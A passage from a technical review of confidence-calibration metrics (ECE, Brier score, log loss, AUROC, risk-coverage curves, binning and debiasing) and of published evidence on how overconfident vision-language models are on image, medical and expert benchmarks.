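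When the classifier gives all five scans a confidence of 0.9, the calibration term is 0.09, resolution is zero and uncertainty is 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.33. At 0.6, the calibration term is zero and the score falls to 0.24. To lower the score further without becoming more accurate, the classifier would have to give higher confidence to the scans it is more likely to get right. The calibrated system that gave half its answers 90% confidence and half 30% has the same accuracy, but its resolution is 0.09, which lowers its Brier score to 0.15.

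*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) combines resolution and uncertainty into a single "sharpness" term, which other authors call refinement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Ferrer and Ramos showing that every strictly proper scoring rule splits into calibration and refinement.

A single Brier score doesn't show how much each part contributes to it. The score also depends heavily on accuracy. A system that is right 95% of the time and always says 95% has a Brier score of 0.048, well below the 0.15 of the system with two confidence levels, even though its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Dividing each Brier score by its uncertainty term makes the comparison fairer. The constant system then gets 1, meaning no improvement over reporting the overall accuracy, and the other gets 0.63. Without this adjustment, Brier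 scores from two benchmarks of different difficulty can't show which system has better confidence scores.

Log loss is another strictly proper scoring rule:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln c_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

Log loss runs from 0 (best) to infinity. For the five scans it is 0.98, falling to 0.67 at a confidence of 0.6. Guo and colleagues describe a version they call negative log likelihood, which uses the probability of the correct label rather than the probability that the system's own answer is right, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

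Log loss penalizes near-certain mistakes much more than the Brier score does. One wrong answer at 100% confidence makes it infinite, which is a problem for verbalized confidence because models can write "100%". Researchers then have to cap the confidence values, and the cap affects the result. If one of 100 answers is wrong at 100% confidence, that answer adds 0.07 to the average log loss with a cap of 0.999, but 0.14 with a cap of 0.999999. A paper that reports log loss for written percentages should therefore state its cap.

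### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC ignores the values of the scores and uses only their order. If *c*<sup>+</sup> is the score of a random right answer and *c*<sup>−</sup> that of a random wrong one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-).$$

It runs from 0 (order completely reversed) to 1, and scores no better than chance give 0.5.

The five scans have the same score, so every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and AUROC is 0.5. When the classifier switches to a score of 0.6 for every scan, ECE falls to 0 but AUROC stays at 0.5. Any system that always reports its overall accuracy (its base rate) as its confidence, as System A does, has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

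ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because a system can minimize it without any information about which individual answers are correct. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, makes this objection. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies the confidence of language models, reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE for the same reason.

AUROC has the opposite gap, because any recalibration that preserves the order of the scores leaves it unchanged, however much their values improve. Byun and colleagues applied Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, to the verbalized confidence of VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On open-ended medical questions, average ECE fell from 0.419 to 0.042, while AUROC for Qwen3-VL-8B stayed at 0.710.

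Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment. That seems right when a person reads the confidence score, but not when an automatic gate uses it, because the gate mainly depends on how well scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which AUROC measures.

The risk-coverage curve shows what such a gate would achieve at each possible cut-off. Sort the answers from highest to lowest confidence and imagine that the system gives only the first *k*. Its coverage is *k*/*n*, and its risk is the share of those *k* answers that are wrong:

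$$r_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-y_i)$$

The curve plots risk against coverage. The area under it is the average risk across all coverage levels:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k$$

Both quantities range from 0 (best) to 1. The accuracy-rejection curve is the risk-coverage curve with both axes reversed, so the area under it is 1 minus AURC. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports an area of this kind alongside ECE and the Brier score.

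If all five scans have the same confidence score, they can't be ranked, and choosing among them at random gives an expected risk of 0.40 at every coverage level. Suppose instead that the classifier assigns confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to the scans it gets right, and 0.6 and 0.3 to the ones it gets wrong. As coverage grows from one scan to five, the risk is 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40, which averages 0.20. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would lower the average to 0.13. AUROC is 0.83, because the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

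| Metric | 0.9 each time | 0.6 each time | Varied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, 10 equal-width bins | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 |
| MCE, same bins | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| RMS calibration error, same bins | 0.30 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Mean confidence on wrong answers | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Absolute gap | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Log loss | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
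| AURC | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking. A system with a 5% error rate that orders its answers at random has an AURC of about 0.05, which is better than any order of the five scans could achieve. The area also includes coverage levels that nobody would use. A hospital that plans to let a system answer 80% of questions needs to know the risk at 80% coverage. Where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, a score such as effective reliability can subtract a penalty for each mistake.

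### How the bins change the result

The varied scores have the best Brier score, log loss and AUROC in the table but the worst ECE, because each scan falls in its own bin and ECE compares its score with a single outcome. With two equal-width bins, ECE would be 0.12. With one bin it would be 0, because mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. Five answers are far too few to choose among these figures, but ECE depends on the choice of bins in large datasets too.

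Wide bins hide errors by averaging them out. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 81% confidence and are right 91% of the time, while the other half have 89% confidence and are right 79% of the time. Every score is off by 10 points, but mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin's gap is 0. Kumar, Liang and Ma prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They construct a case where the binned error is 0 while the true RMS error is at least 0.49.

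They also found this effect in practice when they recalibrated an image classifier on ImageNet and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images, using bins with equal numbers of images. With 15 bins the error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high. Two papers can therefore report different errors for the same model just because they used different bins.

Equal-width bins work worst when nearly all scores are close to 1, as they often are for VLMs. Most answers land in the top bin, and the other bins hold too few to estimate accuracy. When every answer falls in the top bin, as with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on VQAv2, ECE is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Because of this crowding, Byun and colleagues chose ACE, which uses equal-count bins, as their main metric. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020)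 found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins in simulations based on ten image classifiers.

*A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that equal-count bins also have a problem where scores are sparse. Suppose 950 of 1,000 scores lie above 0.95 and the other 50 are spread between 0 and 0.95. With ten bins of 100 answers, the lowest bin holds all 50 low scores and 50 high ones. Large errors among the low scores can then cancel out in the bin's averages.

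Tied scores also cause problems for ACE, especially with verbalized confidence. If a model writes "95%" for 700 of 1,000 answers, ten equal-count bins must split those 700 across at least seven bins. The split depends on the order of the file, so sorting it differently can change ACE. With the five scans at 0.9, ACE is 0.30 with one bin but 0.42 with five. Once each bin holds a single answer, ACE equals the absolute gap and so favours extreme confidence. When a system uses only a few distinct scores, giving each score its own bin avoids splitting ties.

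In Byun and colleagues' results for verbalized confidence on open-ended questions, ECE and ACE were almost identical before Platt scaling, at 0.419 and 0.418. Afterwards, ECE was 0.042 but ACE was 0.100. Ties or small bins may explain part of this gap. ACE's equal-count bins may have revealed real errors that ECE averaged out, or they may have added noise, and the two averages alone can't show which.

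### Small samples and confidence intervals

Chance can make a calibrated system look miscalibrated. Suppose the classifier gives each of the five scans a confidence of 0.6 and has a 60% chance of being right about each. It will get exactly three right, which gives an ECE of 0, only 35% of the time. The expected ECE is 0.17. ECE counts gaps in either direction as positive, so chance errors add up instead of cancelling.

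Sampling noise makes the expected ECE positive even for a calibrated system. If such a system has 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins, with accuracy near 80% in each, its expected ECE is about 0.07. With 2,000 answers, it is about 0.02. Using more bins reveals more of the true error but adds noise because each bin has fewer answers. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive bounds on the bias and the number of bins that minimizes those bounds.

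Roelofs and colleagues also tested how many answers it takes to detect miscalibration with a 5% chance of a false alarm. In their simulation, detecting a 2% RMS error took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. VQA-RAD has 3,515 questions, so a 2% RMS error would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Bias in a calibration metric can also lead researchers to choose the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE gave the same method as choosing by their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, while choosing by their own metric did so for seven.

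A bootstrap interval estimates how much a metric would vary from sample to sample. The researcher draws *n* answers at random, with replacement, from the original *n* and recomputes the metric. The researcher repeats this, say, 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If a benchmark has several questions about each image, it is safer to draw images with all their answers, because answers about the same image tend to be right or wrong together.

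For the five scans at 0.9, this procedure gives an ECE interval from 0.10 to 0.70. The interval excludes 0, but that doesn't show that the classifier is miscalibrated. If each answer had a 90% chance of being right, the classifier would get three or fewer right 8% of the time. The bootstrap measures variability but doesn't remove ECE's upward bias. No resample of these five scans can have an ECE of 0, because five answers can't be exactly 90% correct.

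A better way to test whether a system is miscalibrated is to compare its ECE with that of a simulated calibrated system. The researcher keeps the system's scores, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its score, and computes ECE, repeating the simulation many times. If the observed ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) takes a more formal approach and develops an interval for the squared calibration error.

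### Debiased, kernel and smooth estimates

Meteorologists found a way to subtract most of the bias. Kumar, Liang and Ma give the formula for a system with a limited set of scores. If *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* answers have score *c<sub>k</sub>* and accuracy *a<sub>k</sub>*, the debiased squared error is

$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left[(c_k-a_k)^2 - \frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k-1}\right]$$

The second term estimates how much chance adds to the squared gap. Subtracting it for the five scans at 0.9 gives 0.09 − 0.06 = 0.03, or an RMS error of 0.17 instead of 0.30. At 0.6 the result is −0.06, and a negative value means the data show no sign of miscalibration. Kumar, Liang and Ma proved that the number of answers needed for a given precision grows with the square root of the number of bins for the corrected estimate, and with the number of bins itself for the uncorrected one. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*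 (2020), which applies the correction to medical predictions, cautions that the correction term becomes large when bins are small and their outcomes vary widely.

ECE uses absolute gaps, which are harder to correct. Kumar, Liang and Ma treat the accuracy in each bin as a random draw around its observed value, simulate how much this noise inflates the gap, and subtract that amount. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the simulation with a faster calculation.

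Roelofs and colleagues propose a "sweep" method that chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until accuracy no longer rises from each bin to the next. In their realistic simulations, its average bias was about 31% smaller than that of the debiased estimate, though the debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated models. The method assumes that higher confidence never means lower accuracy, which Roelofs and colleagues justify by how classifiers are trained. That argument doesn't clearly extend to percentages that a VLM writes out.

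Some kernel methods avoid bins by estimating accuracy at each confidence level from all the answers, giving more weight to those with nearby scores. The kernel density estimator that Roelofs and colleagues tested was the least biased method for perfectly calibrated models but by far the worst for realistic ones, apparently because its rule for setting how quickly the weight falls with distance didn't suit scores crowded near 1.

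The kernel calibration error compares pairs of answers. For each pair, it multiplies the two differences between outcome and confidence, and it gives more weight to pairs with similar confidences. For a calibrated system, these products average out to 0. For the five scans at 0.9, the average over pairs is 0.03, the same as the debiased squared error. This metric is harder to interpret than ECE because it also depends on the chosen weighting.

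Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced, uses a weighted average of answers with similar confidence and sets the width of the neighbourhood from the data, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a number of bins. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) argues that smooth ECE keeps ECE's other main drawbacks, and proposes a metric based on how useful the scores are for decisions. A system that always reports its base rate would still do very well on smooth ECE. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that plots based on smooth ECE made two recalibration methods hard to compare, because the plots don't show how sharp the predictions are.

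*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) smooths the scores by adding random noise to them before the final conversion to a probability. Evaluators still have to decide how much to smooth, because choosing the amount of noise is much like choosing a kernel's width. For most evaluations, it would be enough to report a debiased or smooth estimate next to ordinary ECE and see whether the conclusion changes. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) does something similar. It compares equal-width, equal-count and smooth estimates, and resamples the data to measure uncertainty.

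### Choosing what to report

Developers often report no calibration metric. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC use only confidence scores and outcomes. As *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) points out, they don't measure whether confidence stays stable when someone rewords the question. They also don't measure whether an agent's trajectory supports its confidence, which requires a separate grounding score.

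| Evaluator's question | Metrics that answer it |
|---|---|
| Is confidence too high or too low overall? | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
| How far is confidence from accuracy at each level? | Reliability diagram, with ECE or ACE as a summary |
| Are some gaps especially large? | RMS calibration error; MCE if every bin holds many answers |
| How sure is the system when it is wrong? | Mean confidence on wrong answers, using the same questions for each system |
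| How good are the probabilities as a whole? | Brier score and its three parts |
| Does the system make near-certain mistakes? | Log loss, with the cap on scores stated |
| Do the scores separate right answers from wrong ones? | AUROC |
| How many errors remain if the system holds back its least confident answers? | Risk-coverage curve, and risk at the planned coverage |
| Could chance explain the measured error? | Debiased estimate; comparison with a simulated calibrated system |

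At a minimum, an evaluation should report the number of answers, accuracy, mean confidence, ECE or ACE with the type and number of bins, the Brier score, and AUROC. Each metric should have a bootstrap interval. The evaluation should also include a reliability diagram with a histogram of the confidence scores. If the system will abstain on some cases, it should also report the risk at the coverage the system's builders plan to use.

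## How well calibrated are vision-language models when they answer questions about images?

Most VLMs tested are overconfident when they answer questions about images, often by 20 points or more. The error varies with the model, the questions and the source of the confidence score. The best-known figures for 2026 frontier models come from a test in which only 14% of the questions need an image, so they are limited evidence about calibration in VQA.

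### Ten models on five benchmarks

In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked ten VLMs to reason step by step, answer, and then write their confidence from 0% to 100%. The models answered questions about images from many academic subjects (the MMMU-Pro benchmark), questions about videos, short factual questions about pictures, and mathematics problems with diagrams (MathVista and MathVision).

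The models fell into three groups. Instruction-tuned models, such as GPT-4.1, have mainly learned to follow users' instructions. Text reasoning models, such as o1, have also learned to work through a problem in words before answering. Visual reasoning models, here OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, use images within their reasoning and not only as a starting point. The table shows eight of the ten models on two of the benchmarks.

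| Model | Group | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | Text reasoning | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| Kimi-VL Thinking | Text reasoning | 45.2% | 0.433 | 30.5% | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
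| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Instruction-tuned | 38.7% | 0.496 | 24.9% | 0.660 |
| Kimi-VL Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 38.7% | 0.492 | 28.3% | 0.612 |

GPT-4.1 seems to have written similar confidence percentages on both benchmarks, even though its accuracy was 22 points lower on MathVision. ECE is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence can be at most accuracy plus ECE. For GPT-4.1, that sum is about 97% on both benchmarks. Xuan and colleagues found most of the models overconfident across a wide range of scores, so GPT-4.1's mean confidence was probably close to 97% both times.

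By contrast, o3 was less confident when the questions were harder. Its mean confidence must have been between 69% and 78% on MMMU-Pro and at most 67% on MathVision. On MMMU-Pro, o1 was nearly as accurate as o3 but had five times its ECE, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the difference between models.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the better calibration of o3 and o4-mini to reasoning with images. That may be right, but these are only two models, both closed and from the same company, and the paper acknowledges that outsiders cannot examine why they do better. Their calibration also differs a lot. On MathVista, where the comparison is unusually fair because all ten models had accuracies between 43% and 50%, o3 had an ECE of 0.242 and o4-mini had 0.388, which is closer to the small instruction-tuned Qwen model's 0.418 than to o3's score.

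The evidence that reasoning in text helps is weaker. Of the two versions of Kimi-VL, the one trained to reason had the lower ECE on MMMU-Pro (0.433 against 0.492). But it was also 6.5 points more accurate, and mean confidence was at most about 88% for both versions, so its lower ECE seems to come from more correct answers rather than more cautious confidence. On the factual picture questions, the reasoning version was more accurate but had the higher ECE (0.476 against 0.421).

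### The same problem as a picture and as text

MMMU-Pro has a version in which the whole question appears inside the image, as it would in a photo of an exam paper. Most models, including o3 and o4-mini, were less accurate and worse calibrated on this version. The instruction-tuned models all had an ECE above 0.4.

That comparison changes how the model receives the question. Xuan and colleagues also used IsoBench, a benchmark that presents the same problem once as an image and once as text. For example, a mathematical function might appear as a graph in one version and as an equation in the other.

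| Model | ECE with images | ECE with text |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.037 | 0.081 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.058 |
| o1 | 0.265 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.216 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.431 | 0.200 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.467 | 0.284 |

The miscalibration is clearest on the mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 on the text versions and 0.353 on the image versions. Most models found the text versions easy, so near-certainty was close to justified. On the image versions, the model was right only 60% of the time, and its ECE suggests a mean confidence of about 96%. A user who had learned to trust its confidence on typed equations would be badly misled when asking about graphs.

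Even when chess puzzles were presented as text, every model answered fewer than 10% of them correctly, and only o3 was at least moderately calibrated.

Xuan and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with a two-step prompt for the Qwen models. The model first describes the image and rates its confidence in the description, then solves the problem with that rating available to it. For the 72B model, ECE on the image versions fell from 0.431 to 0.365. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which could account for half of the drop in ECE. Simply asking the model to reconsider and rate its answer in a second query lowered ECE to 0.402.

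### Open models on medical images

Byun and colleagues tested eight open VLMs from three families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on English questions pooled from three medical datasets: VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. For their main results, they measured confidence by agreement among 20 samples rather than by the percentages the models write.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | ECE |
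|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.298 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.338 | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.304 | 0.307 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.220 | 0.227 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.192 | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.218 | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.279 | 0.285 |

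All eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 60.5% of questions correctly, with a mean confidence of 94.3%. Even if all 20 samples had agreed on every question it got right, its mean confidence on the questions it got wrong would have to be at least (0.943 − 0.605) / 0.395, or about 86%, which means it usually repeats the same wrong answer across samples.

Larger models weren't reliably better calibrated. From the 2B to the 32B version of Qwen3-VL, accuracy and confidence both rose by about 9 points, so overconfidence stayed at 30 points. InternVL3-38B was less accurate than the 8B version, and LLaVA-NeXT's overconfidence grew from 21 to 28 points as the model got larger. Byun and colleagues compared each model with the next size up in its family on three splits of the questions. ACE improved in 8 of the 15 comparisons and worsened in 7.

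Those 15 comparisons come from only five pairs of models, so they can't rule out a modest benefit from size. Results on the general benchmarks are also mixed. Xuan and colleagues measured a lower ECE for Qwen2.5-VL 72B than for the 7B version on MMMU-Pro, MathVision and the video questions, but a higher one on MathVista and the factual pictures.

Prompting models to reason step by step improved calibration little or not at all. Most alternative ways of asking for a percentage did no better than a plain request, and often did worse. The exception was asking for several guesses with a probability for each, which lowered average ECE on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.356 for the 7–8B models. That is still a large error, and post-hoc recalibration reduced it far more than this prompt did.

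Agreement among samples generally gave better calibration than written percentages, but the ranking depends on the model. On open-ended questions, Qwen3-VL-8B had an ACE of 0.400 from agreement and 0.363 from its written percentages, so agreement was worse calibrated even though it required generating 20 answers.

**Open and closed questions.** For confidence written as a percentage, average ECE was 0.243 on closed questions, such as those with a yes/no answer, and 0.419 on open-ended ones. Byun and colleagues suggest that this is because a fixed set of options constrains the model. Two other factors probably contribute. A model that guesses between yes and no is right about half the time, which limits how overconfident it can be. Free-form answers also rely more on the automated judge, whose strictness inflates measured overconfidence.

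However, the confidence scores are worse at separating correct from incorrect answers on closed questions. For the three 7–8B models, AUROC across both kinds of confidence score ranged from 0.52 to 0.66 on closed questions and from 0.60 to 0.76 on open-ended ones. A hospital that wanted to send doubtful yes/no answers to a radiologist would get little help from these scores, even though calibration error is smaller on closed questions.

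None of the eight models had special medical training, and such training might not improve their calibration. Byun and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on radiology data improved accuracy but often made calibration worse.

These findings also may not hold for the strongest closed models. Heavy overconfidence about images isn't universal, since o3 had a low ECE on MMMU-Pro. But GPT-4.1, which is also closed and is far more accurate than the small open models, had an ECE of 0.321 on the same benchmark. Knowing a model's accuracy or whether it is open or closed therefore isn't enough to predict its calibration.

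### Frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions with short, checkable answers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Models give an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and another model, o3-mini, marks the answer.

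The table compares two models from the launch results, two from later in 2025, and four that Scale Labs listed on its leaderboard by May 2026. The last column gives the error each model would have had if it had reported 100% confidence every time.

| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error at constant 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 72 | 78 |
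| GPT-5 | 25% | 50 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 54 |

Calibration errors have fallen a long way since launch, but not always because the models' confidence better matches their accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error is 38 points lower than GPT-4o's, but nearly all of that drop comes from answering more questions correctly. Its error is within 3 points of what it would be if the model were always certain of the same answers, while GPT-4o's was 8 points below its own equivalent figure. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro were well below theirs.

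On the newest leaderboard, from Scale Labs, models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. The second entry on the list has the lowest calibration error, 20 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy but an error of 51 points. Some newer entries, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, have an accuracy figure but no calibration figure.

Scale Labs treats high calibration error with low accuracy as strong evidence that models hallucinate, or make up answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) objects that calibration error measures only how good the stated probabilities are. A model that invents every answer and gives each one 0% confidence would have an error of 0, and a model that is always right at 0% confidence would have an error of 100%. The objection is correct by definition, but a model with 3% accuracy and an error of 89 points must be giving high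 confidence to many wrong answers, and users would object to that whether or not it is called hallucination.

A bigger problem with using HLE as evidence about VQA is that only about 350 of its 2,500 questions need an image, and the leaderboard pools them with the rest. If a model's confidence were 40 points too high on every text question and 60 points too high on every image question, the pooled error would be about 43, and readers couldn't tell that the model was more overconfident on images. The HLE figures therefore can't show whether the 2026 models match o3's calibration on MMMU-Pro or fall short of it. Developers' own reports may not help much, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the ones they checked.

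### How choosing hard questions inflates overconfidence

HLE's contributors tried each question on several frontier models before submitting it. They could submit a short-answer question only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors say low scores are therefore partly by design. The same filter raises measured overconfidence, even for a model that was perfectly calibrated on the unfiltered questions.

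Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions at 80% confidence, and each gets 80 right. Both are calibrated. A benchmark builder then keeps only the 20 questions that A got wrong. A gets none of these right, so it looks overconfident by 80 points. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, B might get only 8 of the 20 right. It would then look overconfident by 40 points, even though the builder didn't use B to choose the questions. If B's mistakes were unrelated to A's, B would get about 16 of the 20 right and still look calibrated. The filter distorts other models' results only to the extent that they share the mistakes of the models used to choose the questions.

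Filtering could greatly increase the calibration error measured on HLE. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them stumped the models. A single model that solved the other 81% and gave every attempt a confidence of 81% would be calibrated on the attempts overall, but off by 81 points on the questions that passed the filter, because it got all of them wrong. This is an extreme case, since each real model presumably solved fewer than the whole panel did, and some attempts were probably reworkings of the same question. Still, an error of 80 points on HLE doesn't show that the error on ordinary questions is anywhere near that large.

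The imaginary model does so badly because its confidence never varies. If a calibrated model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones well, it has low confidence in most of its wrong answers and in most of its answers to the questions left after filtering. A high calibration error on HLE is therefore partly a sign of poor discrimination. This interpretation supports the argument by the Center for AI Safety and its co-authors that models ought to recognize when questions exceed their abilities. People often ask AI systems questions that their usual tools couldn't answer, so a model that can't recognize such questions will be overconfident in practice too.

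The filter probably affects newer models less, because contributors didn't use those models to choose the questions, and newer models may make different mistakes from older ones. This may account for some of the improvement since launch. Scale Labs reports that HLE-Rolling, an updated version of the test from September 2026, swaps some easy questions for harder ones. When results are compared across versions, this change could raise a model's calibration error even if the model is the same.

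Keeping only the questions that models fail also lets in questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. *HLE-Verified*, a paper from Alibaba, confirmed only 668 of the 2,500 questions as written. It revised another 1,143, in some cases changing only the worked solution, and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain. It then scored seven models on the text-only questions before and after the revision.

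| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 40 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 56 | 49 |

For each of these models, calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, as one would expect if the models' confidence stayed the same and only the marking changed. The effect was much larger on questions whose wording or reference answer had been corrected, where GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, one of which was among the seven, but every model's error fell, including those of its competitors. Flawed questions therefore seem to explain 7 to 10 points of the error on the full text-only set. The remaining 32 to 63 points come from some mixture of the filter and real overconfidence, which can't be separated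 using HLE alone.

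## Does a model's confidence depend on what it saw and how it reasoned?

Suppose 90% of the bananas in a set of test photos are yellow. A VLM could answer "yellow" to every question about a banana's colour with 90% confidence, and it would be perfectly calibrated on those photos without using them. It would also give "yellow" 90% confidence for a green banana or a completely black photo.

ECE can't show whether a model's confidence depends on the picture or on its reasoning, because it uses only confidence scores and outcomes. To find out, researchers have to change the picture or the reasoning and see whether the confidence changes.

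### Answering without the picture

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and asked four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, the questions without telling them the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Part of that accuracy comes from guessing. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% by guessing would keep 71% of its accuracy.

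They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat the frontier VLMs, and it beat radiologists by more than 10%. Luck can't explain this result, so the wording of the questions evidently gave away many of the answers.

When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images without supplying them, the models described visual details without hedging more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers didn't ask for numerical confidence, so this is evidence only about wording, but it suggests that a missing image often doesn't make a model sound less sure.

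*Seeing without Looking* (2026) found instead that its models' accuracy fell to near chance without an image. The results may differ because the two papers used different models, questions and prompts. Yet its models' accuracy barely changed when the image was severely damaged, so even models that need an image may not need much of it.

Models can fail to use part of a picture they receive. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the region each question was about and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. Across six open VLMs and three benchmarks, the probabilities hardly moved in 40% to 97% of cases. In a sample of these cases, the output of each model's image encoder still reflected the blur. A simple classifier could use that output to tell blurred from clean pictures 72–79% of the time, but the model's top token changed in only 2–11% of cases.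 Some unchanged answers are reasonable, since a blurred dog can still be recognizable.

Models probably fill the gap with language habits, which are answers they learned from text. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) found that Gemma 3 models were right less often when the language habit was stronger, and that strong habits could override the evidence in the picture. How much this harms calibration depends on how typical the picture is. If a habit gives the right answer for 90% of ordinary photos, 90% confidence is justified on those photos but much too high on unusual ones.

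### Confidence when the picture gets worse

Du, Wang and colleagues directly tested whether a model's confidence depends on what it saw in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (CVPR 2026; MLLMs are multimodal large language models, here VLMs). They added increasing amounts of noise to the parts of an image that mattered for the question. Accuracy fell steeply, while mean confidence stayed almost flat.

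Their confidence score isn't a probability. For each token of the response, they take the *k* most probable candidates and average the negative logarithms of their probabilities, then average over all *T* tokens:

$$C = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_{t,i}$$

*C* is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the negative logarithms of the other candidates' probabilities are large. In the paper's examples, 17.3 counts as high confidence and 15.2 as low. The table shows how altering the images changed *C* for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, before and after the researchers trained the model to respond to noise.

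| Image | Change in *C*, before training | Change in *C*, after training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 | 66.2% | 63.8% |
| Part hidden | −0.24 | −1.13 | 66.2% | 65.1% |
| Different viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 | 65.4% | 63.1% |

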